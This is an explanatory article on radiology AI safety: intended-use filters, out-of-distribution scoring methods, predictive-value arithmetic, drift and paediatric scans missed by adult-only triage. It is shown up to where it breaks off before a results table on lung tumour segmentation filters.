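# Anomaly detection and clinician approval in radiology AI

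## Radiology AI and the two safeguards around it

Radiology AI is software that analyses medical images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and mammograms. It returns an alert, a mark on the image, a measurement, a probability of disease or a draft report. Most of it uses machine learning. Developers fit a model to a large set of past scans with known findings, and hospitals then run the model on new ones. An error can leave a disease undiagnosed or lead to treatment for a healthy patient.

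Hospitals rely on two safeguards against this. Automatic monitoring is additional software, sometimes just a set of counts and charts, that checks for scans or results on which the AI is unreliable. Clinician approval means a doctor, usually a radiologist, reviews a result before it is used. How much each safeguard helps depends on what has gone wrong, which is easiest to see by following a single scan.

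### One head CT, from scanner to signed report

A patient has fallen and hit their head, and the emergency doctor orders a head CT to look for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). The scanner produces a stack of cross-sectional images in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends them to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the archive where radiologists open scans. A routing rule sends a copy to the AI, which may run inside the hospital or on a vendor's servers. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* evaluated a commercial haemorrhage detector from Aidoc that is cloud-based and starts automatically as soon as the scanner has finished.

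Moscow began using haemorrhage detectors routinely in April 2022, and *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* describes the process. The city's imaging system sends each study to the AI services, which take at most six minutes. They return a structured report, a numerical probability that something is wrong, and an extra series of images with the suspected bleeding marked, which is filed beside the originals. Other products return more, such as the one in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, which also classifies the type of haemorrhage and measures the volume of blood.

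The Moscow radiologist then writes a conclusion and can use the AI's output as an aid. The system stores the conclusion and the AI's output, and every month experts check a random sample of 80 studies for each AI service.

Some products act earlier, on the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one deployment that cut the median time to detect a haemorrhage from 512 minutes to 19. That is probably far from typical. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a systematic review of 38 studies in which the mean saving in turnaround time for haemorrhage was 4.3 minutes, although turnaround time is a different interval from time to detection. Across conditions, software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification.

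However, reordering moves flagged scans up and unflagged scans down, so a bleed that the AI missed may wait longer than it would have without AI. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists this as an open question.

The radiologist's signature turns the reading into the official report, but someone may act on the AI's output before the radiologist signs. Lee and Youn (2026) point out in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that emergency physicians or neurologists may be the main people acting on a triage alert.

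### What the products do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies these products by their output and how clinicians may use it. The definitions are in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations.

Triage software notifies chosen clinicians that a scan may be urgent. It may not point to a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue, and the ordinary standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". FDA's *Product Classification* also rules out any output from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. FDA (2020) cleared CuraRad-ICH, a haemorrhage product, on these terms. In principle, radiologists must therefore still read every scan and find any bleed themselves, whether or not they get an alert.

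Detection software marks places on the image that may be abnormal, directing the clinician's attention to them. Under the FDA's definition, it is not meant for triage, recommending a diagnosis or replacing a radiologist's review. A recent example is DeepHealth's chest X-ray product. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

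Diagnosis software characterises a finding, for instance by rating how suspicious a lesion is for cancer. Many products also detect findings, and some of these measure them too, for example by giving a nodule's diameter or a bleed's volume. According to Qure.ai's announcement, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), its qCT Lung software detects, characterises and measures lung nodules between 4 and 30 mm.

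In June 2026 the FDA published a classification for machine-learning measurement software with a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify the software. A hospital's AI can therefore change after installation even if nothing else does. The manufacturer must explain in the labelling how users will learn of each change.

The newest kind of radiology AI drafts reports. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe models that process images and text together and write a report directly from the scan. Most of these models handle chest X-rays because large public collections pair those images with reports. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that its drafting product had received European certification for 182 findings on CT, including head CT. The product supplies a list of findings, which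 the hospital's reporting system can use to prepare draft text.

The United States is behind in authorizing generative AI devices. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) found none authorized as of September. Aidoc's tool for drafting chest X-ray reports has a "breakthrough" designation (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026), which brings priority review but is not a clearance. A drafting product from Harrison.ai has the same designation and remains investigational. The company reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in its own pilot study (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The FDA (2026) was collecting comments until 19 October on how to regulate generative devices.

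Most AI medical devices authorized in the United States are for radiology. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) put radiology's share of FDA-authorized AI devices at about 76% in December 2025. The share was still 76% in Mesko's September 2026 count (1,230 of 1,614 devices). Lee and Youn found that radiology's share of authorizations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

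These authorization counts show little about how many hospitals use the products or whether patients benefit. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of 1,357 cleared devices, of which only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. Because there is so little evidence before a device is sold, what hospitals do afterwards matters a good deal.

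### Five ways a result can go wrong

Suppose the patient with the head injury is bleeding and the final report does not mention it. The AI may have contributed to the omission in several different ways.

The scan may have been out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differed from the model's training data in a way that may make the output unreliable. Some cases are obvious, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model. Others are subtle, such as a head CT taken just after doctors have removed a clot through a catheter, when leftover contrast agent can look like blood. Automatic monitoring can in principle catch both kinds by checking that the scan fits the product's intended use or by scoring how far the image departs from the training data. A radiologist will immediately recognize the knee X-ray as a mistake and will know that the post-treatment CT is an unusual case, but may not know whether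 the training data included such cases.

A sliver of blood against the skull is easy to miss even on a standard CT, and an OOD check wouldn't flag the scan because nothing else about it is unusual. A monitor that estimates how uncertain the AI's answer is for that patient might help. Fang and colleagues built one that measures how many of five separately trained models agree with the AI. When their monitor was wrong, the cause was typically an extremely subtle haemorrhage or a feature that closely resembled one, and those cases are difficult for radiologists too. This affects how much protection the AI and the radiologist provide together. If each misses 10% of bleeds, 1% of bleeds get past both only if their misses are unrelated. If the same scans are hard for both, the figure is higher, possibly much higher.

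A third possibility is drift, a change over time in the scans, the patients or the AI's performance after deployment. For example, the hospital may buy a new scanner, or a nearby trauma centre may close and send its patients over. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* uses "data drift" more broadly, to include a model's first day in an unfamiliar hospital. That case has more in common with OOD inputs, since nothing has changed since installation. Drift can occur without any single scan looking odd, so a radiologist who sees one case at a time is badly placed to notice it. The natural safeguard is monitoring that pools results over weeks or months, but many hospitals don't do much of this. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice as frequently manual, reactive and ad hoc, relying on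 informal user feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports.

The AI may never process a scan because a network connection fails, a technician renames a scanning protocol so that the routing rule no longer matches it, or the patient falls outside the product's limits (a2z Radiology AI's drafting software, for example, takes only adults). This is dangerous because a missing result can look the same as a negative one. OOD scores and uncertainty estimates can't help, because both need a scan to work on. The remedy is software that compares the scans taken with the results returned and marks any scan without a result as "not analysed" on the worklist. Clinician review also covers this failure completely, provided that the radiologist reads unflagged scans with full attention.

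Finally, the AI may have been right and the clinician may have misused the result. A radiologist dismisses a true alert as one more false alarm, or an emergency doctor takes silence from a haemorrhage detector to mean that the skull isn't fractured either. Monitoring that looks only at the AI will find nothing amiss. Clinician approval is the step that failed, so it takes a second reader to catch the mistake, or software that compares the signed report with the AI's output and queries any disagreement. (The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong result because a machine produced it, is automation bias.)

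### Why most alarms can be false even when the AI is accurate

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a detector separates sick from healthy patients. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it labels positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it labels negative. Researchers measure both against a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether each patient has the disease, such as pathology, follow-up or expert consensus.

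A clinician looking at an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive calls that are correct. PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity, and prevalence, which is the share of scanned patients who have the disease.

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

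The positive predictive value (PPV) of a haemorrhage detector, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common haemorrhage is among the patients scanned. If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 head CTs and 5% of the patients are bleeding, it flags 45 of the 50 patients with a haemorrhage and 95 of the 950 without one. Of its 140 alarms, 45 are correct, a PPV of 32%. At 30% prevalence, the same detector has a PPV of 79%.

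These prevalences are realistic. Among 682 trauma patients, *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* found bleeding in 38.4% of those with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. The table shows the hypothetical detector's results for 1,000 patients at each rate.

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Missed bleeds | PPV |
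|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.4% (major trauma) | 346 | 62 | 38 | 85% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 30 | 79% |
| 9.6% (minor trauma) | 86 | 90 | 10 | 49% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |

So an alert in one department can deserve a good deal of trust while an identical alert in another is about as likely to be wrong as right. If a hospital starts scanning more patients with minor injuries, a smaller share of its alerts will be correct, even with no change in the software. To raise the PPV at 5% prevalence to 79% with the same sensitivity, the developers would have to raise specificity from 90% to almost 99%.

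The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that looks for wrong AI results instead of disease. At 5% prevalence, the detector returns 860 negative results, of which 5 are wrong, and 140 positive results, of which 95 are wrong. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of wrong results and 10% of right ones. Among the negatives, it raises about 90 warnings to find 4 or 5 missed bleeds, so roughly 19 in 20 of those warnings waste the radiologist's time. Among the positives, about 95% of its warnings are correct. The assumed rates are generous, since the monitor may well struggle with the same scans that misled the AI.

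Fang and colleagues saw this pattern with their monitor. Warnings about positive results improved accuracy at every prevalence they considered. For negative results at low prevalence, false alarms often outweighed the gains, and the researchers caution that needless alerts can undermine trust. This is a problem because wrong negatives are the errors that leave bleeds undiagnosed.

Audits also work less well when a disease is rare. At 5% prevalence, a monthly random sample of 80 scans, the size Moscow uses, would contain about four bleeds. On average, a detector with 90% sensitivity would miss 0.4 of them and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 70% would miss 1.2, a difference too small to detect reliably from one month's sample.

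## Checking that a scan fits the system's intended use

Before a radiology AI analyses a scan, a filter checks whether the scan fits the product's intended use, which the manufacturer must specify. The FDA's conditions for triage software, reproduced in Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke*, require the labelling to describe the intended patients, the compatible scanners and protocols, the requirements for input images and the situations in which the product may fail.

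Products that do similar jobs can be cleared for different patients and scans. FDA (2026) cleared Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise, which flags suspected strokes on brain CT taken without contrast agent, for patients aged 22 or older. The clearance summary compares it with two earlier stroke products. Rapid NCCT Stroke is for "adults only", while Aidoc's BriefCase accepts patients from 18 but needs a contrast CT of the head's arteries. A hospital that runs several products therefore can't use one "adult head CT" rule for all of them.

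### Rules on the DICOM header

Every DICOM file has a header with fields that describe the patient, the exam and the image. The filter compares these fields with the product's limits. The rules below are typical, and each is listed with one way it can fail.

| Header field | Example of a rule | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Accept patients aged 18 or older | The hospital registers an unidentified child under a placeholder birth date, which makes the child an adult in the header |
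| Body part | Accept "head" | A technician scans the head and neck together under the code for "neck" |
| Modality (type of scan) | Accept CT | A radiation dose report, saved as an image, has the code for CT |
| View | Accept frontal chest X-rays | A technician takes a side view and leaves the default setting in place |
| Slice thickness | Accept slices of up to 5 mm | The slices are thin enough, but some are missing |
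| Contrast | Reject scans with contrast agent | Nobody filled in the field, or the contrast is left over from an earlier procedure |

The scanner fills in some fields automatically, while others depend on what staff type or which protocol they select. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study that found that CT exams were often mislabelled.

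If a scan's age field is empty, accepting the scan may give a child a result from software meant for adults, while rejecting it may leave an adult with a bleed without a result. If a filter wrongly rejects 2% of 1,000 head CTs, and 5% of the patients have a haemorrhage, the 20 rejected scans will include one haemorrhage on average. The detector's published sensitivity doesn't account for these missed cases if researchers calculated it only from scans that the AI analysed. A detector with 90% sensitivity on the scans it receives would catch about 88% of all the bleeds.

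### Choosing the series and checking image quality

After accepting an exam, the filter has to pick the right series, or set of images, because one head CT usually contains several. These may include an overview for planning the scan, thick and thin slices, a version sharpened to show bone, and slices in other directions. The filter often picks a series by its name, so it may find no match if somebody renames one. A wrong match is arguably worse. If the filter picks the bone version, which is noisier, the noise can hide a thin bleed and the AI may still return an ordinary-looking result.

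Software can also check the image itself. Zamzmi and colleagues, most of them FDA researchers, built a method to separate axial CT images (the usual horizontal cross-sections) from CT images in other directions. It detected 98.0% of unsuitable images, but its overall accuracy was only 91.3%. This means it must have rejected more than 8% of the suitable images, which is a lot of scans to lose if nobody notices the rejections.

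Quality checks look for faults such as motion blur, streaks from metal, missing slices or part of the head lying outside the image. Some of these faults are formal exclusions. For example, Rapid NCCT Stroke excludes scans with excessive motion. It also excludes patients whose ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) are very thin, which a header rule can't detect.

Deciding how strict to make a motion check is hard. A confused patient with a head injury may be more likely than average both to move during the scan and to be bleeding, so a strict check can exclude scans from some of the people who most need a fast reading. But a lenient check lets through images that may mislead the AI.

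### Rejecting plainly foreign images

Researchers call inputs far-OOD if they are obviously unlike what the system was built for, and near-OOD if the difference is subtler. Far-OOD inputs are fairly easy to reject. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by staff of the medical AI company VUNO, tested whether OOD detection needs deep learning. The task was to accept standard colour photographs of the retina and reject everything else, including brain MRI, chest X-rays, skin photographs, endoscopy images and other kinds of retinal image. The researchers gathered 61,143 images from public datasets and set aside 15,234 for external testing.

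Their classical method computes 39 hand-designed features, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and feeds them to 100 decision trees. The deep learning method fine-tunes ResNet-18, a standard neural network that learns its own features. Both had an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other. The table gives results at the highest and lowest image resolutions.

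| Method | Resolution | External accuracy | Time per image on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Full | 98.8% | 396 ms |
| Classical | One-eighth | 99.9% | 31 ms |
| Deep learning | 512 × 512 pixels | 100.0% | 229 ms |
| Deep learning | 64 × 64 pixels | 99.7% | 183 ms |

The accuracy figures slightly overstate how well the filter works. About 96% of the external images were foreign, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored about 96%. The researchers also list one skin dataset and one endoscopy dataset in both the training pool and the external set, so the external test may not be fully independent of the training data.

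The classical method's sixfold speed advantage over deep learning, 31 ms against 183 ms, depends on loading the model afresh for every image. Loading takes 173 of the 183 ms. A server that keeps the model in memory would avoid most of that, and the remaining steps take 10 ms for deep learning and 16 ms for the classical method. Either method is fast enough to run on every scan.

Hand-designed features may not work as well in radiology. A retinal photograph is round and reddish with a dark border, which makes it unusually easy to recognise. Zamzmi and colleagues could not separate chest X-rays from other medical images using simple measures of brightness and texture. They reached 99.5% accuracy when they used features learned by a neural network.

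Near-perfect scores also depend on which foreign images the researchers choose. In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, Gupta and Monga (2026) tested a two-step filter on 50 brain MRI images and 50 foreign images (photographs, X-rays and non-medical images). The first step rejects an image if its red, green and blue values differ by 20 or more on average. The second uses the tumour classifier's confidence and how far the image's features are from the training data. Together, the two steps were 99% accurate.

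The first step, which only checks for colour, was 97% accurate on its own. It can't distinguish a clean brain MRI from one ruined by motion, or from a brain CT, because all three are greyscale. Gupta and Monga acknowledge that their benchmark lacks brain CT, ultrasound and corrupted MRI. Hospitals are much more likely to submit one of these by mistake than a holiday photograph.

The benchmark is also tiny, with only 50 images in each group. Even a filter that caught all 50 foreign images could plausibly miss up to about 6% of similar images in the long run. The reported error rates are also inconsistent. An image has to pass both steps, so the combined filter should reject at least as many brain MRIs as either step does alone. However one reads the results table, the combined filter rejects fewer than one of the steps does alone. The discrepancy is only a few images, but each image changes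 an error rate by two percentage points.

### When adult-only software skips a child's scan

A child's head CT can have a correct header and excellent image quality and still fall outside the intended use of software made for adults. A filter that works properly will reject the scan. The child's safety then depends on what the staff believe has happened.

In September 2022, when every imaging triage algorithm cleared by the FDA was for adults only, the American College of Radiology (ACR) warned in *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022) that such algorithms were an immediate threat to children in health systems that also treat adults. The British Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), describes the warning as being about an AI tool that failed to detect a haemorrhage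 in a child. The ACR presented that case as an illustrative scenario, so it may not describe a real patient.

There is some anecdotal evidence of real confusion. In *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (2022), Sammer, who chaired the ACR's working group on AI for children, reported at least a couple of instances in which staff took the absence of a flag to mean that the AI had found nothing abnormal, when it had not run on the children's scans. There are many opportunities for this mistake, because only just over a quarter of children's CTs take place in children's hospitals, according to the ACR's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022). Many of the rest probably go onto worklists that also include adults' scans.

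The RCR gives a fuller example, which it calls hypothetical, although the same appendix also refers to "an anonymised clinical example". A busy general hospital uses AI to move abnormal head CTs to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with an intracranial haemorrhage has a scan, but the tool is not approved for children and doesn't prioritise the scan. The radiographer notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming the AI will flag it. Adults and children share one list, so the child's scan doesn't stand out. The radiologist finds the bleed several hours later.

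Without the AI, the radiographer might well have phoned about the child's scan, so the software removed a human safeguard for a patient whose scan it would not analyse. Flagged adult scans can also move ahead of the child's in the queue, even with a product like Annalise Enterprise, which never lowers a scan's priority, according to FDA's clearance summary.

If the AI analyses a scan and sends no notification, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Annalise Enterprise's labelling warns users not to treat the absence of a notification as ruling out a stroke. In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about similar stroke software, and AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* quotes the agency's concern that providers "may not be fully aware" that the products are only for prioritization and triage. If the AI never ran, the absence of a notification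 is no evidence at all, but the worklist can look the same in both cases.

In the RCR's example, the hospital keeps the tool for adults and redesigns the worklist so that every child's head CT automatically goes to the top, whether or not it looks abnormal. The RCR also recommends a backup, such as having radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist or check that the AI has prioritised the right cases.

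This is a sensible fix, but most of the scans it moves up will be normal. *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a haemorrhage in 8.6% of 1,996 head CTs from patients aged 6 to 17. At that rate, a hospital would move up about 11 scans without a bleed for each one with a bleed, which is probably acceptable where children are a small share of the patients. The rule also relies on the age field, so it would not move up the scan of an unidentified child with an adult's placeholder birth date.

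The redesign also doesn't help an adult whose scan the filter drops because of a missing field or a renamed series. For those patients, the worklist should show a reason beside the "not analysed" mark, and a person needs to set the priority. The hospital should also count rejections by reason, since a sudden rise may mean somebody has changed a protocol. The RCR's monitoring guidance includes checking that the AI processes all relevant scans and getting failure rates from the vendor. ACR's *pediatric radiology ai resources* adds a check on whether children wait longer when triage covers only adults.

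Another option is to use software designed for adults on some children's scans. In the study of 6- to 17-year-olds, an adult-trained haemorrhage detector had 94.2% sensitivity and 94.7% specificity, comparable to its performance in adults, and its PPV was 62.5%. Streak artefacts caused 21.6% of the false alarms, even though the researchers had excluded scans of inadequate quality. The study was retrospective, and the researchers want prospective validation before the detector is used on children in practice.

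These results do not extend to younger children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports that, among healthy children under 11, models trained on adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart gave more false positives the younger the child was. Adjusting for differences in image contrast did not fix this. A filter that accidentally lets young children's scans through could therefore cause harm. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* warns that a haemorrhage tool meant for adults could falsely alarm or reassure clinicians treating a child.

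Finding out what age limit to set is often difficult. In *Safe for kids?*, a 2025 study that the RCR cites, Kelly and colleagues found that suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* cites what is probably the same study for the finding that only 4 of 213 radiology AI devices had clear labelling for use in children. The RCR advises hospitals to have the vendor confirm in writing which patients it has trained and validated the product for.

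Even a clear label doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the software on children. Of the 149 AI devices across all of medicine that were labelled for children in 2024, manufacturers had validated 28 on data that included children and 22 on adults alone. There was no information for the other 99.

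## Scoring how far a scan departs from the training data

A scan can pass every check on its header and image quality and still be unlike anything in the AI's training data. The patient may have a disease that no training scan showed, or the hospital may own a scanner that the developers never used. No simple rule covers all such cases, so researchers compute a score that rises as a scan becomes less like the training data. The software flags any scan whose score exceeds a threshold.

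In this field, a "normal" scan is one that resembles the training data, so a scan showing tumours is normal for a tumour detector. Developers usually set the threshold using normal scans alone, because they can't know in advance what foreign scans will look like. They often choose the value that accepts 95% of normal scans, which produces about 50 false alarms per 1,000 normal scans however good the score is. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more foreign scans through.

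### Five ways to compute the score

The cheapest scores use the AI's own output. The last layer of a classifier produces one number, a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

The **maximum softmax probability** score is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities. If a haemorrhage detector's logits are 2 for "bleed" and 0 for "no bleed", the probability of a bleed is 88% and the score is 0.12. With logits of 0.2 and 0, the probability is 55% and the score is 0.45. The method assumes that a model is less confident on unfamiliar scans.

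The **energy score** uses the same logits but skips the conversion to probabilities:

$$E = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i/T}$$

$T$ is a constant, often 1. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, whereas energy also depends on their size. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, but the energies are about −2.1 and −12.1. A scan with higher energy counts as further from the training data, so the scan with logits of 2 and 0 looks more suspicious.

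Other scores use features, the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers on the way to an answer. To compute the **Mahalanobis distance**, developers run the training scans through the network, save the features from one layer, and calculate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A new scan with features $x$ then has the squared distance

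$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

This is the distance from the average training scan, measured in units of the usual spread in each direction.

The Mahalanobis distance works best if the training features form a single bell-shaped cloud. The **nearest-neighbour** score, which doesn't need that assumption, is the ordinary distance $\lVert x - z_{(k)} \rVert$ from the new scan's features to those of the $k$-th closest training scan. Using, say, the fifth closest scan instead of the closest prevents a single unusual training scan from making a similar new scan look normal.

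**Reconstruction error** needs a separate model. Developers train it on normal images, either to compress and rebuild them or to remove noise that the developers have added. The score is the average squared difference between the $n$ pixels $v_i$ of the new image and the rebuilt pixels $\hat v_i$:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-\hat v_i)^2$$

A model trained only on normal head scans will probably reconstruct a foreign object badly. But a small object changes few pixels, so it may hardly affect the average error.

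Many hospitals have black-box products, whose weights, training data and internal values they can't inspect. That rules out some of these scores.

| Score | What it needs | Can a hospital compute it for a black-box product? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The probability of each answer | Only if the product reports probabilities |
| Energy | The logits | Rarely |
| Mahalanobis distance | Inner features for the new scan and for a set of normal scans | Only with features from another network |
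| Nearest neighbours | The same, with the normal scans' features kept on file | Only with features from another network |
| Reconstruction error | The images | Yes |

Zamzmi and colleagues trained their own network to separate healthy from abnormal chest X-rays in adults, then used its features to detect children's X-rays and other types of image. A hospital could do the same with its own archive, but it would then be measuring how far a scan departs from that archive, which may not resemble the vendor's training data. A scan that is typical for the hospital could still differ greatly from the scans used to train the product.

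### How an unusual feature can go unnoticed

Suppose a network has just two features, A and B, which are uncorrelated and average zero over the training scans. A has a variance of 4 and B has a variance of 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

$$D^2 = \frac{A^2}{4} + \frac{B^2}{0.25}$$

If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of training scans have a squared distance below 5.99, so the developers use 5.99 as the cut-off. A scan at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25 and passes. A scan at (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9, so the software flags it, although in ordinary distance it is half as far from the centre as the first scan.

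Usually this is what the developers want. A might track overall brightness, which varies a lot between ordinary scans, while B tracks the symmetry of the skull, which varies little. But suppose a metal clip, absent from all the training scans, pushes A up to 3. This falls within the ordinary variation in brightness, so the scan isn't flagged. A alone would have to exceed 4.9 to trigger a flag, compared with 1.2 for B. Something new can therefore go undetected if it changes the features that already vary most.

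### Measuring how well a score works

As with the far-OOD filters, an AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. Below 50%, foreign scans tend to score as more normal than the normal ones.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. FPR95 is the share of foreign scans that the software accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal scans, so lower is better. A detector with a respectable AUROC can have a poor FPR95. In one of the lung CT tests below, the energy score had an AUROC of 88.6% but an FPR95 of 39.9%.

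### Confidence is a poor guide to unseen diseases

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 scores on three benchmarks built from 14 datasets. One benchmark uses microscope images of tissue, another uses videos of surgery, and the radiology benchmark uses brain MRI. For the radiology benchmark, the researchers trained a network on T1-weighted scans, a standard type of MRI, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. The near-OOD test contained T1-weighted scans showing strokes or large tumours, and head CTs of people from the original dataset. The far-OOD test contained MRI of the heart and abdomen.

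| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.5% | 78.5% |
| Energy | 49.4% | 69.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers combined | 99.5% | 100.0% |

On the near-OOD scans, both scores based on the network's output performed at about chance level. The network's output for "normal cognition" was almost identical on scans with strokes and on ordinary scans. This isn't very surprising, because the network can give only two answers and wasn't trained to be less confident when a scan showed a stroke. It was also mediocre at its own task, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 73.7%, which may have made its confidence less informative than a better model's.

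Confidence can be misleading because models are sometimes more confident on unfamiliar images than on normal ones. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival, altered the mix of exposure times and X-ray tube currents. The unfamiliar scans tended to produce larger logits than the normal ones, and under the usual energy rule, larger logits make a scan look more normal. Gutbrod and colleagues found a similar pattern in surgical video. When their network labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on normal images and 94% on images from a different kind of operation.

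Scores based on features do better, and have done so for years on images plainly unlike the training data. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) used Mahalanobis distance to separate ordinary chest X-rays from X-rays with the wrong body part or orientation, with an AUROC of 99%. Subtler differences are harder to detect, and performance on them depends a good deal on how developers prepare the features.

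### Reducing thousands of features to a few

Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked with networks that outline the liver on MRI or CT. Such networks have far more inner features than a typical classifier. The researchers also redefined an OOD scan as one on which the network outlined the liver badly, with a Dice coefficient below 95%. Dice measures the overlap between the AI's outline and a reference outline, from 0 to 100%. This definition is closer to what a hospital wants to know than whether a scan came from a foreign dataset.

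The first network was trained on 337 MRI scans. On the raw features, inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours, and the resulting Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 48%. The average distance was 1,203 for training scans, 1.47 billion for well-outlined test scans and 1.52 billion for badly outlined ones. The distances were probably this large because there were far more features than training scans. The training scans then don't vary at all in most directions, so any new scan gets a very large distance.

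The researchers tried principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations that capture the most variation among the training scans. With 256 combinations, the AUROC rose to 93% and the calculation took under three seconds. The nearest-neighbour score was more robust, reaching 87% on the raw features and 94% after the researchers averaged neighbouring feature values.

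PCA can also miss unusual scans, because it discards the directions in which training scans vary least. In the two-feature example, a developer who kept only A would give the scan at (0, 1.5) a score of zero.

The same methods did not do equally well on other networks and test sets. The table gives AUROCs for detecting badly outlined livers.

| Network | Test scans | Badly outlined | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Maximum softmax probability |
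|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, original | 27 | 14 | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| MRI, larger dataset, same design | 352 | 7 (Dice below 80%) | 85% | 87% | 57% |
| MRI, larger dataset, nnU-net design | 352 | 349 | 96% | 98% | 45% |
| CT, nnU-net design | 248 | 22 | 68% | 65% | 72% |

The 98% is less impressive than it looks because only three of the 352 scans counted as well outlined. Woodland and colleagues also tried many settings and reported the best one for each method, so the figures for Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours are probably optimistic. Even so, no method worked well on CT. Softmax did best there, but a hospital using it to catch 90% of the bad outlines would also flag 57% of the good ones.

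Energy scoring reached between 55% and 67%, but this result is hard to interpret because the formula in the paper omits the exponential. The comparison is still valid if the omission is only a misprint, but if the researchers ran the formula as printed, they tested something other than energy scoring.

### Teaching the filter what foreign scans look like

The scores above use normal scans only. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, added examples of foreign scans. Their filter, RF-Deep, sits on top of a network that outlines lung tumours on CT. It works in four steps:

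1. The network outlines whatever it takes to be a tumour. On foreign scans it typically outlines something tumour-like too, and with confidence.
2. The software cuts out four overlapping cubes, 128 mm on each side, around the outlined regions.
3. The network's inner layers turn each cube into features at five levels of detail.
4. A random forest, a set of 1,000 decision trees that vote, estimates the probability that each cube is foreign. The scan's score is the average over the cubes.

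The researchers fine-tuned the network on 317 lung cancer scans and tested the filter on 140 others. The near-OOD scans were chest CTs from patients with pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) and from patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. The far-OOD scans showed kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then FPR95.

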